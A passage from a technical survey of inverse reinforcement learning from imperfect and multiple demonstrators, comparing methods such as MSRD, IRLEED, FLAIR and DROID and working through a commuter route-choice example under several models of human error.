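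This reward does have the form r + bᵢ, but its purpose was to keep the program trying human strategies. A program that explores at random will almost never learn to build and use aircraft, for example, because every clumsy first attempt makes it play worse. In a simplified test, conditioning on human strategies and rewarding the program for following them raised its rating from 1,400 to 1,540, so the addition made it better at the shared task. When the program played against people online, Vinyals and colleagues used a version that was free to choose its own strategy. They didn't infer anybody's reward or examine why people play badly. The citation therefore shows that engineers have added strategy rewards to a task reward, but it isn't evidence that people's errors come from such additions.

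### One shared network and one for each style

MSRD is still worth understanding, because later methods reuse its structure. It writes the reward behind style i as r + αᵢbᵢ, where the researcher sets the weight αᵢ in advance. One neural network represents r, and each style has a network of its own for bᵢ. Training builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that SSRR also started from. For each style in turn, the algorithm does the following:

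1. Run the current policy for that style and collect its behaviour, along with some demonstrations that carry the same style label.
2. Estimate the probability that each state-action pair came from a demonstration, using D(s, a) = exp(rᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(rᵢ(s, a)) + πᵢ(a | s)). An action that earns a lot of reward but that the policy rarely takes gets a high D.
3. Adjust both networks to raise the average of log D over the demonstrations, plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's own runs, minus αᵢ times the average absolute value of bᵢ.
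4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the combined reward rᵢ, and go on to the next style.

Every demonstration trains the shared network, but only demonstrations in style i train bᵢ. The penalty in step 3 is lower when anything the styles have in common goes into r. The MSRD team first considered training a complete reward for each style and pulling these rewards towards a shared one. They expected this to be slow because the shared network would constrain the others before it had learnt anything useful.

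They tested MSRD on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, with twenty styles such as leaning left or moving back and forth, and moving Hopper, the one-legged robot, forward by hopping or crawling. On runs of varying quality, the learnt shared reward had a correlation with the true task reward of 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for Hopper. An AIRL reward trained on all the demonstrations together had correlations of 0.51 and 0.89, because it mixed the task with the styles it happened to fit best.

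The demonstrations suited the method unusually well. The team produced them by training policies on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from the other policies. This made the additive model true by construction, and the bonuses pushed the styles apart, so a quirk common to all of them was unlikely.

The results for the personal part are weaker. Across the twenty pendulum styles, the learnt style rewards had an average correlation of 0.779 with the true ones, compared with 0.635 for AIRL trained on each style separately. A one-tailed paired t-test gave p = 0.043, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also puts AIRL at a disadvantage, because it estimates the task and the style together but was scored against the style alone. More convincingly, sixteen of the twenty learnt style rewards gave their highest score to the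 demonstration in their own style, when chance would produce about one.

The team also asked ten students each to guide a robot arm through push, slice and topspin table tennis strokes, on both forehand and backhand. After half an hour of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and it returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learnt shared reward averaged 1.476 on nine successful demonstrations and 1.284 after the team altered the same recordings to look like misses. So the shared reward distinguishes hits from misses, at least in these recordings. But the experimenters told the students which stroke to play and kept only successful returns that resembled it. The strokes are therefore assigned styles rather than personal preferences, and the data contain almost no failures.

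Both of MSRD's main assumptions are a problem when demonstrators are imperfect. It needs a style label for every demonstration, and it assumes that everyone does nearly as well as possible on the shared task. The second assumption justifies the penalty on the personal part of the reward, because that part should be small if everyone puts the task first. The penalty is much less justified when people do the task badly.

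### A bias and a β for each person

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) applied the idea to suboptimal demonstrators. Its method, IRLEED, gives each person a bias bᵢ in the reward they pursue and an inverse temperature βᵢ, so a person can be wrong about the goal, erratic in pursuing it, or both. The learner needs to know which person produced each demonstration, but not how good each person's demonstrations are.

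In the simplest version, the shared reward is θ·x(s, a), a weighted sum of features as in maximum entropy IRL, and person i pursues (θ + bᵢ)·x(s, a). Their policy is

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢQᵢ(s, a))

where Qᵢ is the soft Q-value under the person's own reward. The learner looks for the θ, bᵢ and βᵢ that make everybody's recorded choices most probable, and it can get the gradients from a result we already have.

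Multiplying soft Q-values by βᵢ gives the soft Q-values of somebody with an inverse temperature of 1 and reward weights uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + bᵢ). As in maximum entropy IRL, the gradient with respect to uᵢ is gᵢ, the recorded average features minus the predicted ones. The chain rule then gives the rest, assuming that everyone supplies the same number of trips and leaving out a constant factor:

- gradient for θ: Σᵢ βᵢgᵢ
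- gradient for bᵢ: βᵢgᵢ
- gradient for βᵢ: (θ + bᵢ)·gᵢ

Fitting adjusts the shared weights to reduce everyone's gaps at once, with careful people counting for more, and adjusts each bias to reduce one person's gap. It raises βᵢ if the person's recorded trips earn more, under that person's own estimated reward, than the model predicts, and lowers it if they earn less.

If the learner starts with no river bonus for anybody and a β of 0.545, it expects the second driver to take the river road on one morning in twenty. The driver actually takes it on six in twenty. The gap in riverside driving is 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.225, so the gradient of the average log-likelihood for this driver is 0.545 × 0.225 = 0.12 for both the shared river bonus and the personal one, and both increase. The recorded trips also take 1.35 minutes longer on average than predicted, which lowers β. The learner therefore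 adjusts all three parameters, although a change in any one of them could explain the extra river trips.

### Why pooling gives an average demonstrator

Ordinary maximum entropy IRL treats all the demonstrations as one person's. Matching the average features of the whole collection then means matching the demonstrators' average return, as long as the true reward is a weighted sum of those features:

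J(IRL policy) = (1/N) Σᵢ J(πᵢ)

Our two drivers together took the river road on seven of forty mornings. The policy fitted to the pooled record therefore takes it 17.5% of the time and loses 0.945 minutes per morning, halfway between the first driver's 0.27 and the second's 1.62.

This limit applies to the noisy policy that IRL fits. A machine that then finds the best policy under the inferred reward can do better than the average demonstrator. Optimising removes the random part of people's errors but keeps the part they share. In this case, the inferred reward still falls with every minute, so the machine would take the motorway every morning. But if most of the drivers in the collection liked the river enough to prefer that road, the best policy under the pooled reward would be to take the river road.

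### How well IRLEED works

Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators at a time in a grid world where each square has its own reward. They tried 121 combinations of noise and bias, each with 100 random seeds. Policies from IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased, which is when a model that accounts only for noise should do worst. In one example, the demonstrators visited the top left corner too often. Maximum entropy IRL gave that corner too much reward, and IRLEED corrected most of the error.

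The simulated people followed IRLEED's own model, and their biases were independent random draws with an average of zero. Such biases tend to cancel out across people, which makes the shared reward much easier to find.

The table below shows results for Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft, when the algorithms learnt from recordings of three demonstrators without trying any actions themselves. Scores are relative to the best demonstrator in each row. IQ is an IRL algorithm that learns Q-values directly, and IRLEED adds the biases and βs to it. ILEED copies behaviour without inferring a reward.

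| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED outscored the best demonstrator whenever the demonstrators had flaws, but it scored more points when it learned from good data. The best noisy and biased demonstrator scored 171 points, so IRLEED's ratio of 1.34 corresponds to about 229 points, while the 0.98 in the last row, for good data, corresponds to about 271.

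In this experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani added the biases to the Q-values instead of the reward, both when they simulated the demonstrators and when they fitted IRLEED. Every bias in the Q-values corresponds to some bias in the reward, but their sizes can differ a lot, because a small reward bias at each step can add up to a large Q-value bias over a flight.

The method has also learnt from human data in two Atari games, where one set of demonstrations came from skilled people and the other from a trained program.

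| Demonstrations | Space Invaders: IQ | IRLEED | Q\*bert: IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| People only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Trained on both sets of demonstrations, IRLEED scored 17% more than IQ on average and 41% more than ILEED. The people played better than the program, averaging 1,801 points on Space Invaders and 17,340 on Q\*bert, compared with 1,285 and 14,760. Learning from the people alone went badly because their recordings came from a web browser, with different colours and a different frame rate. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can use a mismatched source, but it provides little evidence about human error. All the learnt policies scored well below both sets of demonstrations.

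On Hopper, IRLEED did better than IQ when both learned from demonstrations by one expert and two weaker policies, though not as well as with the expert's data alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the grid world, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than ordinary IRL.

### Which part is shared?

Such a guarantee would need further assumptions, because choices depend on the sum of r and bᵢ, and a sum can be split in any number of ways. For any function c,

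r + bᵢ = (r + c) + (bᵢ − c)

Moving c from everyone's personal reward bᵢ into the shared reward θ changes nobody's behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood of the data, and note that other values do too. If the personal rewards are unrestricted, every θ does, because each bᵢ can make up the difference. Even a shared reward of zero everywhere would fit equally well, with personal rewards accounting for all of the behaviour.

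Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise this danger, and in the versions that use neural networks they penalise large biases. The penalty encodes an assumption that people differ only slightly from a common reward. It also determines the answer. Suppose three equally careful drivers value the river road at 0, 1 and 8 minutes:

- If the penalty is the absolute size of the biases, as in MSRD, the total is smallest when the shared bonus is the median, 1 minute.
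- If it is the squared size, the total is smallest at the mean, 3 minutes.

Both splits fit the three drivers' choices equally well. A route planner that used the shared reward for a fourth driver would take a two-minute riverside detour under one penalty but not under the other. If the drivers share only a preference for saving time, the right shared bonus is 0.

They describe no penalty for the grid world, where the order of fitting seems to have had the same effect. They fitted θ first, then the biases and βs, and repeated the cycle once. If the biases had explained everything θ left unexplained in the first cycle, the gradient for θ would have been zero and the second cycle would have changed nothing. So any correction to θ depended on stopping the fitting of the biases before that point.

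Penalising bias also affects how careless the learner infers a driver to be. The second driver's six river mornings fit either a personal bonus of 4.3 minutes with the first driver's β, or no bonus with a β of 0.157. If the learner penalises biases and leaves β free, it will infer that this driver is careless unless other choices, such as never taking the mountain pass, provide evidence against carelessness.

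Data from more people helps only if their biases cancel out. If biases are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the mean of three drivers' river bonuses will typically be off by 2.3 minutes and the mean of a hundred by 0.4. But if every driver in town avoids the motorway because of a speed camera that the police removed years ago, they all share the same bias. The learner will include this bias in r, and data from a thousand more drivers from the same town will only increase its confidence in the wrong estimate. Data from drivers who had never heard of the camera might reveal the error, but the learner would still have to determine which group was biased.

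*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) had earlier made this kind of assumption explicit by setting a prior probability for how different people's goals relate to one another and updating it on the demonstrations. A prior doesn't remove the ambiguity, but other researchers can see what it assumes and try a different one. The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues avoids the split by assuming that everyone's performance should count under one reward, but it needs an allowance for each person.

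### When the task is already known

The ambiguity largely disappears if the learner knows one of the two parts. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse of MSRD's problem. One person does many tasks. The learner knows the reward for each task, Rₜ, and wants to find the personal part b that the person brings to all of them:

reward in task t = Rₜ + b

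Here b stands for things like courtesy and safety, which are hard to write down. A self-driving car with only a reward for parallel parking might park perfectly but box in the cars next to it. A person who parks with more care reveals something about b, but observing one task isn't enough to identify b, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Observing the person on every possible task would determine b up to a constant added to every state, which doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

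If the learner can design the tasks, it can find b by repeated halving. Suppose it knows that a driver values a riverside trip at between 0 and 16 minutes. It first offers a river road that takes 8 minutes longer than the other route. If the driver takes the river road, the value is at least 8, and the next detour is 12 minutes. If not, the next detour is 4 minutes. After seven choices, the range is an eighth of a minute wide. In the general version, every state offers a choice between staying and leaving for a reference state with zero reward, and the learner adjusts Rₜ separately for each state. It can therefore search all the states at once, and the number of tasks grows only with log(1/h), where h is the permitted error.

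Usually the learner has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues then let it propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal loses more than h. The learner keeps a region of possible values of b, shaped like an ellipsoid, and acts on the value at its centre. Each correction cuts the region through the centre and discards one half. The learner then encloses what is left in a new ellipsoid, which is smaller by a factor of at least exp(−1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown weights. The number of corrections can't exceed

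2d(d + 1) log(4√d / h)

With ten weights and h = 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. That is a worst case, but they also prove that for any method, some sequence of tasks requires a number of corrections proportional to d log(1/h). A learner that needs few corrections has not necessarily found b, because if it is given the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

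These guarantees require the person to make no mistakes with respect to Rₜ + b. One early mistake would permanently send the halving search into the wrong half of the range. The MSRD team objected to a different assumption, that the learner knows every task's reward and its weight relative to the personal part. This is unrealistic in many applications, though for driving the minutes are easy to measure.

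### Fewer labels and less data

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLAIR, a successor to MSRD that does not need style labels. FLAIR receives demonstrations one at a time and first tries to reproduce each new one by mixing policies it already has. A push in table tennis, for example, might be part topspin and part slice. If no mixture comes close enough, FLAIR trains a new style and keeps it if it does better than the best mixture. From 100 demonstrations, it created 17 styles for the pendulum, 10 for Lunar Lander and 6 for a two-legged walker.

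FLAIR also trains the style rewards to match the mixture weights. If a demonstration is 30% topspin, the exponential of its total topspin reward should be 0.3 times that of the pure topspin demonstration. This makes the style rewards more distinct, which MSRD's penalty doesn't do.

The shared reward had a correlation of 0.953 with the true one on the pendulum, but only 0.614 on Lunar Lander and 0.582 on the walker. These results were better than those for MSRD and AIRL, but they suggest that MSRD's near-perfect pendulum score is weak evidence of how it would do on harder tasks. The learner can only infer what is shared from the people it has seen, so the shared reward will be biased if the first demonstrations aren't diverse enough, as Chen and colleagues warn.

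FLAIR's human study came closer to real preferences than MSRD's, because 28 people demonstrated whichever table tennis stroke they liked best. After watching the robot, they rated FLAIR's best mixture 66.9 for doing the task and 96.6 for matching their preference, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for a policy trained from scratch. This is good evidence that mixing known styles helps a robot personalise its behaviour, but the ratings don't test whether FLAIR separated the task from the preference correctly.

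When a robot can't practise at all, it has to learn from recorded data. *DROID* (Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with paths that 37 NASA planners drew for the Curiosity rover on Mars, using only two to five Martian days of data per planner. It splits both the reward and each planner's Q-values into a shared part and a personal part, and penalises both personal parts. On terrain it hadn't seen, its paths ended 0.28 units from the goal on average, compared with 2.76 for the next best method and 7.46 for a version of MSRD adapted to recorded data.

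The split in the Q-values seems to matter more than the split in the reward. When Jayanthi and colleagues trained new policies from the learnt rewards alone, DROID's lead at the goal shrank to 0.43 against 0.68. On cart-pole, policies trained from DROID's reward strayed further from unseen demonstrations than most other methods' policies did, although they gave the recorded actions a higher probability.

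It's also unclear how much the planners differed. A statistical test found significant differences between only seven of the 666 pairs of planners, and five of those pairs included the same planner. Each planner had so few days of data that the test could easily have missed real differences, and some of the differences it found may reflect the terrain each planner had to cross. DROID still gives every planner a personal reward, and assumes that it stays the same over time.

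### More than one thing in common

Two papers from 2026 change what people are assumed to share. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that everyone follows the same hard constraints but may weigh objectives differently. Its method, MOCI, sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups while learning reward weights for each group by maximum entropy IRL. On roads, for example, all drivers obey the same closures, but some care more about time and others about fuel. The method suits tasks with real prohibitions. A habit that everyone shares would still be a problem, because if all drivers avoid a tunnel out of superstition, their routes look the same as if the tunnel were closed.

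*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows rewards to differ between people. It assumes that the logarithms of people's choice probabilities are combinations of a small number of common patterns, so a few weights are enough to describe each person. Researchers can test this assumption on data because it concerns choices rather than hidden rewards. The assumption also saves computing time, since the algorithm solves a planning problem for each pattern instead of each person. With 128 people, the algorithm ran up to 13 times faster than a method that treats everyone separately.

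The same decomposition can personalise the reward models that developers use to train language models. These models learn from people who compare two answers. If rater i has a reward of their own, the softmax model for comparisons becomes

P(i prefers A to B) = exp(βᵢrᵢ(A)) / (exp(βᵢrᵢ(A)) + exp(βᵢrᵢ(B))), with rᵢ = r + bᵢ

To suit answers to a user with many recorded comparisons, a developer needs only the sum rᵢ, however the learner splits it between r and bᵢ. The split matters for a new user, who has no bᵢ yet and gets answers chosen by r alone. If all the raters favoured long answers, the learner would have put that preference into r, and the new user would get long answers too.

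## The same choices read under four models

If a learner fits all four models to the same record, any difference between the answers comes from the models' assumptions. Suppose the record is of 100 trips by one car from home to work. The car took route A on 70 trips, route B on 20 and route C on 10. All three routes were open every time, and the driver chose between them only once per trip, at home, so the Q-value of a route is just its reward, r(A), r(B) or r(C). The learner has no other information about the routes, including how long they take.

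### Two kinds of noise

With three routes, the epsilon-greedy model gives the best route a probability of 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others ε/3. The best fit makes A the best route and sets 1 − 2ε/3 to 0.7, so the slip rate ε is 0.45. Under this fit, the driver picks at random on 45 of the 100 trips, taking A on 15 of them, and takes A on purpose on the other 55.

Under this model, the expected count is 15 trips each for B and C, and the actual counts of 20 and 10 are due to chance. Any reward that puts A first fits equally well, regardless of how much better A is or how B and C rank. The record rules out B as the best route. If B were best, the closest fit would be a slip rate of 1, which makes every choice random and the record about 1.4 trillion times less likely than under the best fit with A first.

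Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the logarithm of the odds gives the gaps directly:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(70/20) = 1.25

r(A) − r(C) = ln(70/10) = 1.95

B therefore leads C by 0.69. With β = 2, all the gaps would be half as large, but A's lead over C would still be 1.55 times its lead over B. Sampling error matters more here. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from 0.76 to 1.75, but the interval for B's lead over C runs from −0.07 to 1.45, so C could be slightly better than B.

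### Do 100 trips separate them?

The log-likelihoods are:

- Epsilon-greedy: 70 ln 0.7 + 30 ln 0.15 = −81.88
- Boltzmann: 70 ln 0.7 + 20 ln 0.2 + 10 ln 0.1 = −80.18

The Boltzmann model fits better by 1.70 in log-likelihood, but it has one more adjustable parameter. For a single choice like this one, the fitted epsilon-greedy model is the special case of the Boltzmann model in which B and C are tied, so a likelihood-ratio test applies. The test statistic is twice the difference, 3.40, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with one degree of freedom (p = 0.065). The 100 choices are therefore not enough to distinguish the models at that level, but about 114 with the same shares would be.

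Even then, the result would count against the epsilon-greedy model without providing much support for the Boltzmann model. With a free reward for each route, the Boltzmann model can match any three frequencies exactly, as long as none is zero. To test it, the learner needs choices from a different set of routes. Here is what each model predicts if one route closes and the driver otherwise behaves as before:

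| Closed route | Boltzmann | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| C | A 77.8%, B 22.2% | A 77.5%, B 22.5% |
| B | A 87.5%, C 12.5% | A 77.5%, C 22.5% |
| A | B 66.7%, C 33.3% | 77.5% for the better of B and C, whichever that is |

Closing C would be a nearly useless experiment because the predictions differ by a third of a percentage point. Closing B would be much more useful.

### An allowed shortfall of 0.1

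Now suppose the learner drops the noise models and assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the driver loses at most δ = 0.1 per trip on average. If r* is the reward of the best route, the condition is

0.7(r* − r(A)) + 0.2(r* − r(B)) + 0.1(r* − r(C)) ≤ 0.1

Some candidate rewards, in the order A, B, C:

| Reward | Average loss | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | No |
| (1, 0.36, 0) | 0.23 | No |
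| (1, 0.5, 1) | 0.10 | Yes |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.07 | Yes |
| (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.09 | Yes |

The first row is the simplest explanation of a driver who mostly takes A, but the allowance excludes it because the other 30 trips would lose too much reward. The second row is the Boltzmann estimate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it is excluded for the same reason. The allowance does permit (0.9, 1, 1), although it makes A the worst of the three routes.

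The last row represents the same preferences as the first with smaller numbers, so the answer depends on how the learner fixes the scale. If the rewards must add up to 1, as Kim and colleagues require, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) passes with a loss of 0.07 and ranks the routes in the same order as the Boltzmann model, but the flat reward also passes.

If the learner instead requires the best route to score 1 and the worst to score 0, only (1, 1, 0) remains possible. Each trip on the worst route now loses a full point, so the average loss would be at least 0.7 if the worst route were A and at least 0.2 if it were B. The worst route must therefore be C. Its ten trips use up the whole allowance, so A and B must score the same. The learner must infer that the driver was indifferent between A and B, despite taking A three and a half times as often.

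This conclusion is also very sensitive to δ. An allowance of 0.09 rules out every reward. An allowance of 0.2 admits (1, 0.5, 0), but also (1, 0, 1), which ranks C above B. An allowance of 0.3 admits (1, 0, 0) again.

If the learner knows from another source that A is best, the driver's deviations limit A's advantage, as in the method of Poiani and colleagues. Our driver takes B only a fifth of the time, so A's lead over B can be at most five times the allowance, or 0.5. A's lead over C can be at most 1. Either lead can reach its limit only if the other is zero.

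More trips on B would lower this cap as well as the Boltzmann estimate. But the allowance sets no lower limit on A's lead, so the learner can't rank A above any other option from these choices alone.

### The first acceptable route

To apply Simon's rule, the learner needs the order in which the driver considered the routes, and this record doesn't contain it. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) studies a person whose preferences and aspiration level stay fixed while the search order varies at random. If no option reaches that level, the person looks at all of them and takes the best.

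A person like this varies their choice only when more than one option is acceptable, and never takes an unacceptable option when an acceptable one is available. Our driver took all three routes, so all three must be acceptable. The counts then show only that the driver thought of A first on 70 trips, of B on 20 and of C on 10. A may come to mind first most often because the radio traffic report mentions it. C could be much better than A and B, but the driver would never find out as long as an acceptable route came to mind sooner.

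Aguiar and colleagues prove that this explanation fits any choice frequencies, even across many different sets of options, if the search order can follow a different distribution for each set. They make the theory testable by assuming that every available option has some chance of coming first. The theory would then be false if our driver never took B when only A and B were open, because B is acceptable and would sometimes come to mind first. But it still fits any driver who takes every open route at least occasionally. Other researchers have therefore used records of the search itself, such as internet browsing histories.

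Kovach and Ülkü (2020) reverse the assumptions. In their model the person always goes through the options in the same order, but the aspiration level varies at random, and a person who finds nothing acceptable chooses nothing. Our record then has at least two opposite readings:

- If the driver considers C first, then B, then A, the level was low enough for C on 10 trips. On 20 trips it was too high for C but not for B, and on 70 only A would do. So A is the best route and C the worst.
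- If the driver considers A first, then B, then C, then A was good enough on 70 trips. On 20 it wasn't but B was, and on 10 only C would do. So C is the best route and A the worst.

Closing A would distinguish these two cases, because the driver would stay at home on 70% of mornings and take B on 20% in the first, but take B on 90% in the second. In Kovach and Ülkü's model, choice frequencies don't generally reveal both the preferences and the search order, but they do in a special case.

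### Two people, one car

Suppose the learner now finds out that two people share the car. Person 1 made 80 of the trips and took A 66 times, B 8 times and C 6 times. Person 2 made the other 20 and took A 4 times, B 12 times and C 4 times. The totals are still 70, 20 and 10.

The 100 trips are enough to show that one policy doesn't describe both people, although they weren't enough to distinguish the two models of noise. Giving each person their own Boltzmann choice probabilities raises the log-likelihood from −80.18 to −65.66. The test statistic is 29.0 on two degrees of freedom, well above the 5% threshold of 5.99.

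With β = 1 for both, fitting each person exactly gives these gaps:

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.11 | 2.40 | 0.29 |
| Person 2 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Shared reward | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

The last row comes from minimising the sum of the squared person-specific terms, with both people weighted equally. This makes each shared gap the average of the two personal gaps. Person 1's terms are 0.93 for A, −0.67 for B and −0.26 for C. Person 2's are the same numbers with the signs reversed, because the shared reward lies halfway between the two people's rewards.

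A's shared lead over B is 0.51, down from 1.25 in the pooled Boltzmann fit to the same trips. Most of the fall comes from giving both people equal weight. If each person were weighted by their number of trips, A's shared leads would be 1.47 over B and 1.92 over C. If the learner penalised the absolute size of the personal terms instead of their squares, any shared lead of A over B from −1.10 to 2.11 would do equally well, and some rewards in that range put B first.

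The data on person 2 are also limited. With twenty trips, A's lead over B for this person could be from −2.23 to 0.03, so this person probably prefers B. The shared lead of 0.51 has a 95% interval from −0.17 to 1.18.

The split matters most when a navigation system is advising person 2. The system would recommend A under either the shared reward or the pooled Boltzmann fit, but B under person 2's own reward, which is 1.10 higher for B than for A.

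### If route A closes

Suppose a landslide closes A, and somebody asks the learner which of the other two routes to take.

| Model | Best route | Order of B and C | Size of A's lead | Personal part | Advice if A closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | A | Unknown | Unknown | Not modelled | None |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | A | B above C | 1.25 over B, 1.95 over C | Not modelled | B |
| Shortfall of 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1 | Unknown | Unknown | If A is best, at most 0.5 over B and 1 over C | Not modelled | None |
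| Same, with best = 1 and worst = 0 | A and B tie | B above C | 0 over B, 1 over C | Not modelled | B |
| Simon's rule, fixed aspiration level | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not modelled | Either is acceptable |
| Person-specific terms, β = 1, squared penalty | A for the shared reward and person 1, B for person 2 | B above C | Shared: 0.51 over B, 1.20 over C | Person 1 leans towards A, person 2 towards B | B for both people |

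No model recommends C, but three of the six rows give no reason to prefer B. The models that recommend B make different predictions about what the drivers will do. The pooled Boltzmann model predicts 67 trips on B out of the next 100. With separate rewards, person 1 takes B on 57% of trips and person 2 on 75%, or about 61 of the next 100 trips if they use the car as often as before. Under Simon's rule, the driver takes B whenever it comes to mind before C. That happened on at least 20 of the original trips and could have happened on up to 90, depending on what would have come to mind after A. If search habits don't change, B's share could be from 20% to 90%.

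All these predictions assume that the closure changes nothing else. If A closes for the whole town, its traffic will move to B and C and slow them down. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route-choice research, points out that such predictions need a model of traffic as well as of the traveller, and warns that a reward that reproduces today's routes can still be unreliable for predicting the effects of a closure or a toll. Overlapping routes are one reason. If C shares most of its length with A, drivers who like A may well prefer C as a substitute, but Luce's rule keeps the odds between B and C at two to one.

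### When one choice leads to another

Drivers on a real network have far too many possible routes to list. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) explains models that avoid listing them by treating a route as a series of choices between road segments.

Suppose that B and C begin with the same turn and divide later at a fork. The driver now turns towards A on 70 trips and towards the fork on 30, and at the fork chooses B 20 times and C 10 times. In every version of the Boltzmann model B beats C by ln 2 = 0.69, and A beats arriving at the fork by ln(70/30) = 0.85. But the versions value the fork differently. Ignoring discounting, the results are:

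| Q-values | Value of the fork | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.41 more than B | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Optimal | Same as B | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| Self-consistent | 0.23 less than B | 0.62 | 1.31 |

Soft Q-values give the same gaps as the single choice because only a route's total reward matters under them. With the other two versions, redrawing the map changes the inferred reward even though the car takes the same route.

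It may be hard to tell from predictions which version is right. Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum entropy IRL with a model based on optimal Q-values on 7,403 taxi trips that were not used to fit either model. The most likely route under maximum entropy IRL matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the other model. The difference was statistically significant but small next to the gap between 1.25 and 0.85.

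The fork lets the epsilon-greedy learner rank B and C, which it couldn't do in the single choice because A was always on offer too. At the fork the driver picks B twice as often as C, so the learner infers that B is better. Across both junctions, 40 of the 130 decisions are then mistakes, and a single slip rate for both gives an ε of 0.62.

A longer sequence also makes it harder to say where along the route the reward comes from. A's log-odds of 1.25 over B now measure the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in future value. Cao and colleagues prove that for a Boltzmann demonstrator with soft Q-values, a learner who knows the policy, the transitions, β and γ can choose any value function v and find exactly one reward to go with it:

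r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

This is because n states with k actions each have nk rewards to find, but the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for the value of each state. This is again the ambiguity of potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

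Suppose γ = 0.9 and each of the three routes has a first half and a second half. If A's second half is worth 2 more than B's, then A's first half must be worth 0.55 less than B's. If A's second half is worth 2 less, its first half must be worth 3.05 more. The driver makes the same choices in both cases, but a diversion could make the best choices differ, as with the shaped reward for the river road.

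The caps set by the allowed shortfall also change, because they now depend on how often the driver faces the choice. Suppose A is known to be best, the driver returns to the junction at every step, and the allowance of 0.1 covers the whole discounted future. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 10, so A's lead over B can be at most 0.1/(10 × 0.2) = 0.05, instead of 0.5.

Person-specific rewards become harder to interpret because people may differ in both their value functions and their discount factors. Suppose that, for both people, the first half of A is worth 2.70 less than the first half of B, and the second half is worth 5.35 more. If person 1 has a discount factor of 0.9, A leads B by −2.70 + 0.9 × 5.35 = 2.11. If person 2 has a discount factor of 0.3, A's lead is −2.70 + 0.3 × 5.35 = −1.10. These are the gaps the learner found for the two people, and similar numbers reproduce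 their choices of C. A learner that gave both people a discount factor of 0.9 would wrongly represent person 2's impatience as a liking for route B.

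## How far the inferred reward goes wrong under the wrong model

Researchers use the Boltzmann model in IRL largely because it is convenient, and few would claim it describes human choices exactly. A wrong model may still be good enough for some purposes. For one common mismatch between the model and the demonstrator, we can calculate exactly what the learner gets right and wrong.

### A scratch or a crash

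Suppose the demonstrator is epsilon-greedy but the learner assumes the Boltzmann model. If the slip rate is ε and each state offers n actions, the learner takes the logarithm of the odds of the best action over any other, divides by β and infers

Q(best) − Q(other) = (1/β) ln((1 − ε + ε/n) / (ε/n)) = (1/β) ln(1 + n(1 − ε)/ε)

The true Q-values don't appear on the right-hand side. With four actions, a slip rate of 0.1 and β = 1, the inferred gap is ln 37 = 3.61 in every state. If a slip scratches the car in one state and causes a crash in another, the learner infers a gap of 3.61 for both. A different β would change this number but keep the two gaps equal, and more data would only make the learner more certain.

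The gap grows with the number of actions, from 2.94 with two actions to 4.51 with ten. A wrong exit therefore looks worse at a junction with more exits, only because each one gets a smaller share of the slips.

The best action in each state still has the highest inferred Q-value, so a machine that can carry out the best policy in the same environment will act correctly. A machine that has to choose between mistakes may choose the wrong one. Suppose the true penalty is 1 for a scrape and 1,000 for a crash, and a car with failing brakes must either scrape two pillars or hit a lorry. Scraping both pillars has a true penalty of 2 but an inferred penalty of 7.22. Hitting the lorry has an inferred penalty of only 3.61, so the car hits the lorry.

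The opposite mismatch is milder. If a learner assumes an epsilon-greedy demonstrator but observes Boltzmann choices at a single junction, it leaves the size of the reward gap between the options undetermined rather than estimating it incorrectly.

### Two firm tastes that look like indifference

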